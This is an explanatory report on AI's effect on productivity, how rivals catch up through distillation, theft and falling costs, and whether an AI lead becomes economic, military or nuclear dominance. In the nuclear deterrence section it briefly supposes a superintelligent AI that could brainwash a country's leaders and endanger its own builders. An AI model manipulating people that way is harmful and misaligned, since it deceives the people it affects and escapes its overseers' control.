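The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This is about the average rate since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the past two years. AI use grew throughout those two years, so either AI's effect on productivity is still small or something else has been offsetting that effect.

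One would expect a small effect from the number of new users. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft's estimate of the share of Americans using AI rose by 6.7 percentage points. If each new user saved 5% of their working time and spent it on equally useful work, output per hour would rise by about 0.3%. If earlier users also learned to save an additional 2% of their working time, that would add another 0.5%. The combined gain of about 0.8% would be very valuable, but productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI.

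New technology can lower measured productivity at first. A hospital that introduces an AI system has to clean up its records, train its staff and run the old system alongside the new one for a while. This work adds to the hours staff work immediately, but the hospital treats more patients only later, if at all. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because productivity dips before it rises.

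Official statistics also miss some of the gains. A free chatbot that explains a medical letter adds nothing to measured output, however useful the explanation is. Statisticians value software that a company writes for itself mainly by what it cost to write. If AI lets programmers write the same program in half the time, the company can appear to have invested half as much in software.

Counting tasks doesn't solve this problem. Programmers uploaded code changes to GitHub, which Microsoft owns, 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier. Microsoft connects the increase with AI coding tools. But an AI agent may upload ten small changes where a person would have uploaded one, and some of the new code will be for programs that nobody uses.

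Data centres create the opposite problem, because they raise output before anyone has used the AI that will run in them. CSIS notes that without information-processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. AI was responsible for less of the growth than this suggests, because the category includes ordinary computers and office software, and much of the equipment came from abroad. When an American company buys $1 billion of servers made in Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American output. Without the data centres, the people and money that went into them would also have produced something else.

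The AI construction boom has less effect on productivity, or output per hour worked, than on total output, because the electricians and builders it employs also add to the hours worked. It can still raise productivity if it moves people into jobs with unusually high output per hour, such as chip design. Productivity could then rise even if AI had not yet made accountants or nurses more efficient.

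### The nearest Chinese evidence

China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes a yearly figure for output per worker, which rose by 4.9% in 2024. This figure isn't comparable with the American one because it covers the whole economy and counts workers instead of hours, so it would rise if everyone worked longer. Nobody can attribute the difference between 4.9% and the American 2.1% to AI, either. Chinese output per worker was growing by about 6% a year before ChatGPT existed, as people moved from farms to factories and offices and firms adopted methods already common in richer countries.

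Falling prices make the Chinese figures harder to interpret. The Harvard Business School AI Institute mentions weak demand and falling prices among the risks of China's strategy, and CSIS reports that total profits in the electric car industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, even though the industry was expanding rapidly. If AI helps a factory make 10% more cars per worker, but competition forces it to cut prices by 10%, its revenue per worker falls by 1%. Statisticians try to correct for price changes, but this is difficult when the cars are also getting better every year. Part of the benefit goes to foreign customers, who pay less for Chinese cars.

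Someone looking for the effect of AI in China would do better to study individual industries than the whole economy. If factories with AI inspection systems began to waste less material than similar factories without them, that would be evidence of a gain. The number of factories that have bought such systems isn't evidence that the systems help.

### What data would allow a fair comparison

Researchers could start by asking random samples of workers in each country the same questions in the same month: how many hours they used AI in the past week, what they used it for, and how long the work would have taken without it. They would need to include people who use an assistant inside another product without thinking of it as AI. Multiplying the share of workers who use AI by the average time they save would give a rough estimate of the effect on productivity.

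People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, but this error is still a reason to check surveys against other evidence. ByteDance, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish comparable figures for how many people use their services each week and for how long. Researchers would still have to avoid double-counting people who use several services.

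To link AI use to output, researchers need to follow the same firms for several years and compare those that adopted AI early with similar firms that adopted it later. They also need to look at whole industries, because if a restaurant chain uses AI to win customers from a nearby café, the chain's sales per worker rise but the country's output may not. Researchers could also ask factories how many of their robots adjust their movements to what their sensors detect, and how many hours those robots run.

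China would also need to publish output per hour for the same industries as the United States, using price indices that adjust for quality in the same way. Both countries would have to report data centre construction separately from the industries that use AI. Otherwise a country that built many data centres but hardly used them could look more productive than one whose hospitals and factories were getting more done.

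## Whether a lead lasts and turns into power

A country gains from being ahead in AI only if it stays ahead long enough to use the lead and its rival can't cancel the benefit. Past technological leads have not lasted. Britain once had a near-monopoly on industrial machinery and America dominated semiconductors, but both lost ground as others imitated them, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a newsletter post about a RAND report of the same name.

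### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nobody can hoard such ideas, so the advantage goes to whoever has the chips, talent and organisation to use them fastest. Companies publish much less than they did in 2017, but rivals can still learn from a product launch that an approach works, and so avoid spending money on approaches that don't.

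Companies can also hire people who know things that aren't in any paper, such as which experiments failed. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper later left Google, and several founded companies. Such hiring works best between companies in the same city. Visas and security rules slow it between the United States and China, although many Chinese researchers studied or worked in America before going home.

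In distillation, a follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the best answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that America's adversaries can distill the public models that the Pentagon relies on without breaking into anything. The copy is usually worse than the original, and it learns little about subjects that the questions left out. The leader can close suspicious accounts, but a determined follower can spread its questions over thousands of accounts.

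A thief who copies the model itself gets all its abilities at once. The parameters are stored as a large file, and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about 1.4 terabytes, would fit on a portable hard drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would not know how to build its successor. Spies can try to steal that knowledge too. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies.

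### What a follower pays

A follower can also wait for prices to fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if the leader pays $1 million for work by its best model, a follower could get work of the same standard for about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two. A follower seven months behind, the average Chinese lag since 2023, would pay about $224,000.

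The rate varies widely from test to test. In Epoch's own example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas at a rate of 13-fold a year the cost would have fallen about 47-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found much slower declines on two sets of mathematics problems. The table applies each rate to the leader's $1 million.

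| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Follower's cost after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a hard high-school contest | 3.2-fold | $310,000 | $96,000 |
| Epoch AI's overall estimate | 13-fold | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| MATH 500, a set of easier problems | 24.5-fold | $41,000 | $1,700 |

These are the costs of using a model, and the cost of building one falls more slowly. At Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress, a follower would need about a third of the original computation after one year and a tenth after two, though cheaper chips would lower the cost further. It is therefore much easier for a country to use last year's best AI than to build it.

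Falling costs do not by themselves bring a follower closer to a leader that keeps moving, because next year the leader's $1 million will also buy 13 times as much. But they do reduce the value of any particular ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If a state relied on one secret ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, everyone else might have it within a year or two.

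### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had not published how it trained o1. DeepSeek trained a model by having it attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarding correct answers. R1 solved about 80% of the problems in the 2024 AIME contest, almost exactly as many as the full version of o1.

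DeepSeek then published the method and the weights, and trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One of these, small enough to run on a good laptop, solved about 55% of the contest problems, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of the year before. This shows how well distillation can work, although DeepSeek was copying its own model and had full access to its reasoning.

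R1 showed that a follower with weaker chips could reproduce a major advance within months, without knowing the leader's method. It also showed how briefly a leader can charge monopoly prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. This 27-fold difference in price probably overstates the difference in cost, because OpenAI could set its price freely while nobody else sold a comparable model. At Epoch's average rate of decline, costs would have fallen only about 2.5-fold in the four months between the two releases.

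The widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and assumed that DeepSeek rented its chips. It left out salaries and earlier experiments, so R1 did not show that anyone could build a frontier model for a few million dollars. In his early 2025 essay, Amodei argued that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost roughly fit the existing trend. He runs a competing company and supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

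DeepSeek's R1 had caught up with what OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI already had a better model. A month before R1's release, OpenAI had announced o3, which solved about 97% of the same contest problems.

### What keeps a leader ahead

A follower that knows what to do may still lack the chips to do it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's spending on computing at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If a rival's grew only twofold, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to the rival's would grow eightfold in three years. But two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion, nearly as much as four of the largest American technology companies together planned to spend in 2026. Growth will probably have to slow, and a follower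 can close some of the gap when it does.

Secrecy blocks some of the routes for catching up. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly so that competitors could not train on it, and outsiders cannot distill a model that a company never releases. Chinese developers may become more secretive as well. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models will not remain free to download. But a hidden model earns nothing from customers, and secrecy does not stop a competitor from making the same discovery independently.

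AI that does AI research could matter more than either, because a delay of a few months in copying could then leave the follower behind by years of progress at today's pace. Published papers and distilled answers would be out of date by the time anyone could use them. Stolen weights would still be useful if the thief had enough chips to run the leader's automated researchers.

A lead might also compound without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models a leading and a following economy and tracks how good each one's AI is, how widely it is used, and how much hardware is available to run it. In the model, better AI is used more widely, which provides experience that improves the AI and extra income that pays for more hardware. The spread of technology and delays in investment help the follower.

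A modest change in one rate can decide whether a lead fades or becomes permanent. Suppose that imitation closes 30% of the gap between the two economies each year. If the leader's reinvestment and experience add 20% to the gap, it shrinks by 10% a year and halves in about six and a half years. If they add 40%, it grows by 10% a year and doubles in a little over seven. Sytsma ran simulations with thousands of combinations of assumptions and found both outcomes.

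In the model, a follower has good reason to act while the gap is small, because later it would have to close a much larger one with relatively fewer resources. Early investment can prevent a lead that grows through use and reinvestment, but in Sytsma's simulations little works against an intelligence explosion that is already under way.

Sytsma's main model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that companies can deploy it reliably. It also holds the rates constant, so the feedback never weakens as ideas get harder to find. The model therefore shows how a lead in AGI could become permanent, but it doesn't show that today's lead is already compounding. Sytsma also distinguishes the capacity for dominance from the intention to use it, and a country with both would still need a way to make a rival obey.

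### From a lead to a victory

In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Andrew Lohn argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. To benefit, a country has to develop AI, deploy it, gain a specific advantage over a competitor from it, and have a theory of victory to turn that advantage into something it wants. It can fail at any of these steps.

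Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, using examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. In each type, better AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. The advantage is negligible in noughts and crosses, because a superintelligent player can only draw against a careful child. In chess, a large enough difference in skill settles nearly every game. Faster technology did harm in finance in 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because faulty software sent out a flood of unwanted orders.

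Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some applications, but thinks bottlenecks, countermeasures and constraints unrelated to AI will limit how many. A lead may also be too small or too brief to be decisive. Asia Society says benchmark leads "flip monthly", which is a fair description of the competition between American companies, though not of that between America and China.

Lohn sorts theories of victory into six categories, including dominance, denial and cooperation. Under dominance, the stronger side enforces its will and the weaker side can do little about it. Lohn considers this America's main approach to AI. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* combined dominance with an inducement. Democracies would have "robust military superiority" and also offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with a wider group of countries.

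Denial means preventing an adversary from reaching its goals. The main American examples are export controls and intellectual property protection. Falling costs limit what denial can achieve. If controls make some ability too expensive for a rival today, a 13-fold yearly fall in price could make it affordable in a year or two. The delay is still valuable to a country with a plan for using it, such as Amodei's proposal to use the time for safety work.

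States that cooperate look for gains on both sides, for example by spreading the supply chain and the rewards across several countries. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose one way to do this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" whose standards made it possible to tell military AI from civilian AI, perhaps with special hardware or watermarks. Companies that joined could win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. A leader would then use its position to set the rules and would not need to defeat anyone.

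### How the chain can break in war

If an American company developed a model that steered drones through jamming better than anything China has, the Pentagon would still have to buy it, put it into thousands of drones and train people to use them, which could take longer than the lead lasts. Once deployed, the drones would still depend on batteries and weather, and Chinese forces could confuse them with decoys. Even if the drones could sink most of an invasion fleet bound for Taiwan, China might blockade the island instead, and the American military advantage would not solve that problem.

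The country that invents a weapon does not always see its best use. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The British navy invented it in 1918, but British officers were the world's best at using battleships and wanted carriers mainly to provide spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval war. Horowitz also expected military AI to spread quickly if most advances came from civilian companies. Stealth technology has few uses outside war, so the countries that have it can keep it to themselves more easily than software that is also used to recommend products or manage farms.

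In the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) break the military question into four smaller ones: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They conclude that the American armed forces should look for ways to use AI that rely on large numbers, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which commanders set a goal and let subordinates decide how to reach it.

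These recommendations do not all favour the country with the best models. Large numbers require factories, and China has far more industrial robots. Deception can cheaply defeat a very good sensor. Suppose a defender hides 100 missile launchers among 900 convincing decoys. An attacker whose AI correctly identifies 99% of the real launchers will still miss one on average. If the AI also mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers, the attacker will waste 90 missiles.

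When both sides in a war have good AI, the defender may have the advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist with an essay in the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves, so better surveillance and targeting should hurt them more than defenders. Widespread hacking could also make any complicated operation risky, because commanders would not know whether an enemy had already compromised their systems. But Fearon accepts that a country could gain a great deal, at least for a while, if it alone could find every flaw in its own software and disable its enemy's communications.

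Even so, a military has to turn an idea into equipment and then learn to use it. Fearon suspects that the most important military effect of AGI may be to make one country's defence industry radically more efficient than others'. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from Perry World House, also expects AGI to bring military advantages, but smaller ones for the first country to develop it than people often assume. In war, each side responds to the other, so even a perfect intelligence would face an enemy trying to deny it an easy victory.

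### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the most important test of whether a lead in AI can become dominance, because China and Russia can respond to a threat to their survival by threatening American cities. Fearon argues that AGI could change this only by enabling either a first strike that removed the rival's ability to retaliate or a nearly perfect defence. Countermeasures exist for each way it might do so.

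| What the leader's AI might do | How a nuclear-armed rival could respond |
|---|---|
| Find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers together | Add decoys, hide more weapons, keep bombers in the air |
| Make the oceans transparent to sensors | Move submarines into large inland lakes such as Baikal, Qinghai or Superior |
| Hack the nuclear command system | Disconnect it from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes |
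| Shoot down incoming missiles | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, torpedoes, or bombs smuggled in beforehand |
| Predict the rival's plans | Choose between plans by tossing a coin in private |

The coin toss illustrates a general limit on intelligence. An AI can't predict the result without detailed information about the coin and the hand that throws it, however well it reasons. Fearon also doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success of a first strike, which would have thousands of uncertain steps.

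Nuclear weapons also limit what a country could do with a much larger economy. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny fraction of its output, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The country that cares most about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker. A runaway economic lead like the one Sytsma describes would therefore not let America or China conquer the other.

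A lead could still bring influence over lesser matters. A government might risk nuclear war to avoid conquest, but it would hardly do so to keep its share of the cloud market or stop a neighbour from signing a trade agreement. Fearon also accepts that the first country to exploit AGI might seize minor territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh after adopting drones early, though earlier military technologies have led to similar gains.

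People who expect superintelligence can reasonably reply that Fearon's countermeasures are ones humans have thought of, and that a system far more capable than humans might find an attack nobody has prepared for. The defender also has to put each measure in place in time. Fearon cites Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to get around missile defences, as evidence that states respond. But the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Russia did not unveil Poseidon until 2018. If superintelligence compressed decades of weapons research into a couple of years, a response that slow would come far too late.

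Fearon objects that the debate becomes meaningless if superintelligence may do anything that physics permits. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but notes that such an AI would also endanger the people who built it. That possibility still makes his conclusion less certain for an extremely rapid intelligence explosion than for gradual progress. A rival government can disperse its launchers and put bombers in the air within days, while the leading state would need time to build many of the sensors, drones and interceptors that its AI designed. Time therefore helps both sides, and a country can prepare for the quickest forms of attack, such as hacking, by disconnecting its systems now.

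A rival might act on fear even if Fearon is right. Another contributor to the collection, Karl Mueller, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more for stability than what it can do. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail could attack, so a lead could make the state that holds it less safe. Sarah Kreps and her colleagues disagree about how speed would affect this danger. Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could shorten the period in which governments have to guess at each other's abilities, while Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument requires openness, which a leading state has reason to avoid if it is trying to stop others from copying its work.

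### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949. No rival could retaliate in kind, so if any technological lead could let a state dictate terms to the world, this one should have.

America did gain a good deal from the bomb. It helped bring about Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet Union's entry into the war. It also reassured Western Europe while the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to fewer than two million. It may have deterred a Soviet attack, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have launched one.

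The monopoly did not give Washington control over Soviet policy. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and Moscow refused. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and in 1948 closed the land routes to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but the planes could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

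Lohn's chain helps explain why America got so little. The country had developed the bomb but had deployed only about nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948. Even if it had used them all, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders were also reluctant to use the bomb again, and Stalin could guess that they would not use it over Berlin.

The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear lead would last. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most probably get its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. It was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given them.

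AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could make an AI lead worth more or less than the nuclear monopoly was. It could be worth more because a leading AI model can help build its successor, whereas having an atomic bomb did not make the next scientific discovery easier. A country can also use AI in limited ways, for example to read a rival's messages, while the bomb was so destructive that threats to use it were often hard to believe. An AI lead could be worth less because someone who steals a model gets the finished product, whereas Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a design but not the plutonium, which took years to produce. Today's leader also faces rivals that can already destroy its cities, which no country could do to the United States in 1945.

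### The space race

Liu and Widder recall that within days of R1's release, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The comparison captures the American alarm but gets the order of events wrong, because R1 reproduced a skill that an American company had shown four months earlier.

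The Soviet Union kept its lead in space for several years and put the first human into orbit in 1961. It gained enormous prestige, but its early success also drove the United States to respond. In 1958 the United States created NASA and a defence research agency that later funded the beginnings of the internet, and passed a law to pay for more teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

Soviet leaders had less success in turning the lead into military power. The rocket that launched Sputnik was also the first intercontinental missile, but it was slow to prepare for launch and expensive to base, so the Soviets deployed only a handful. Many Americans had believed that the Soviet Union was building hundreds, but in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers, and soon afterwards the United States was well ahead. Outsiders could learn very little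 from the Sputnik launch about how many working missiles the Soviets had, and anyone judging military AI from a benchmark faces a similar problem.

The United States won the race to the moon in 1969. It gained prestige and experience in managing very large engineering projects, and its early orders for computer chips had helped a young industry grow. But it did not gain ownership of the moon, because two years before the landing it and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that forbids any state to claim territory there. They could agree on this partly because neither expected the moon to be worth much soon.

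A similar promise about AI would be harder to make, because AI is worth money long before anyone reaches a finish line. Few people could directly buy or use anything from a moon landing, while a company can sell a better model to millions of customers within weeks and spend the income on the next one. The moon race also stopped mattering much once it was over, whereas if AI can speed up its own development, the country that arrives first could gain most of its advantage afterwards. The prestige from the moon landing is therefore a fair guide to what a country might gain from announcing AGI, but not to what it might gain from using it.
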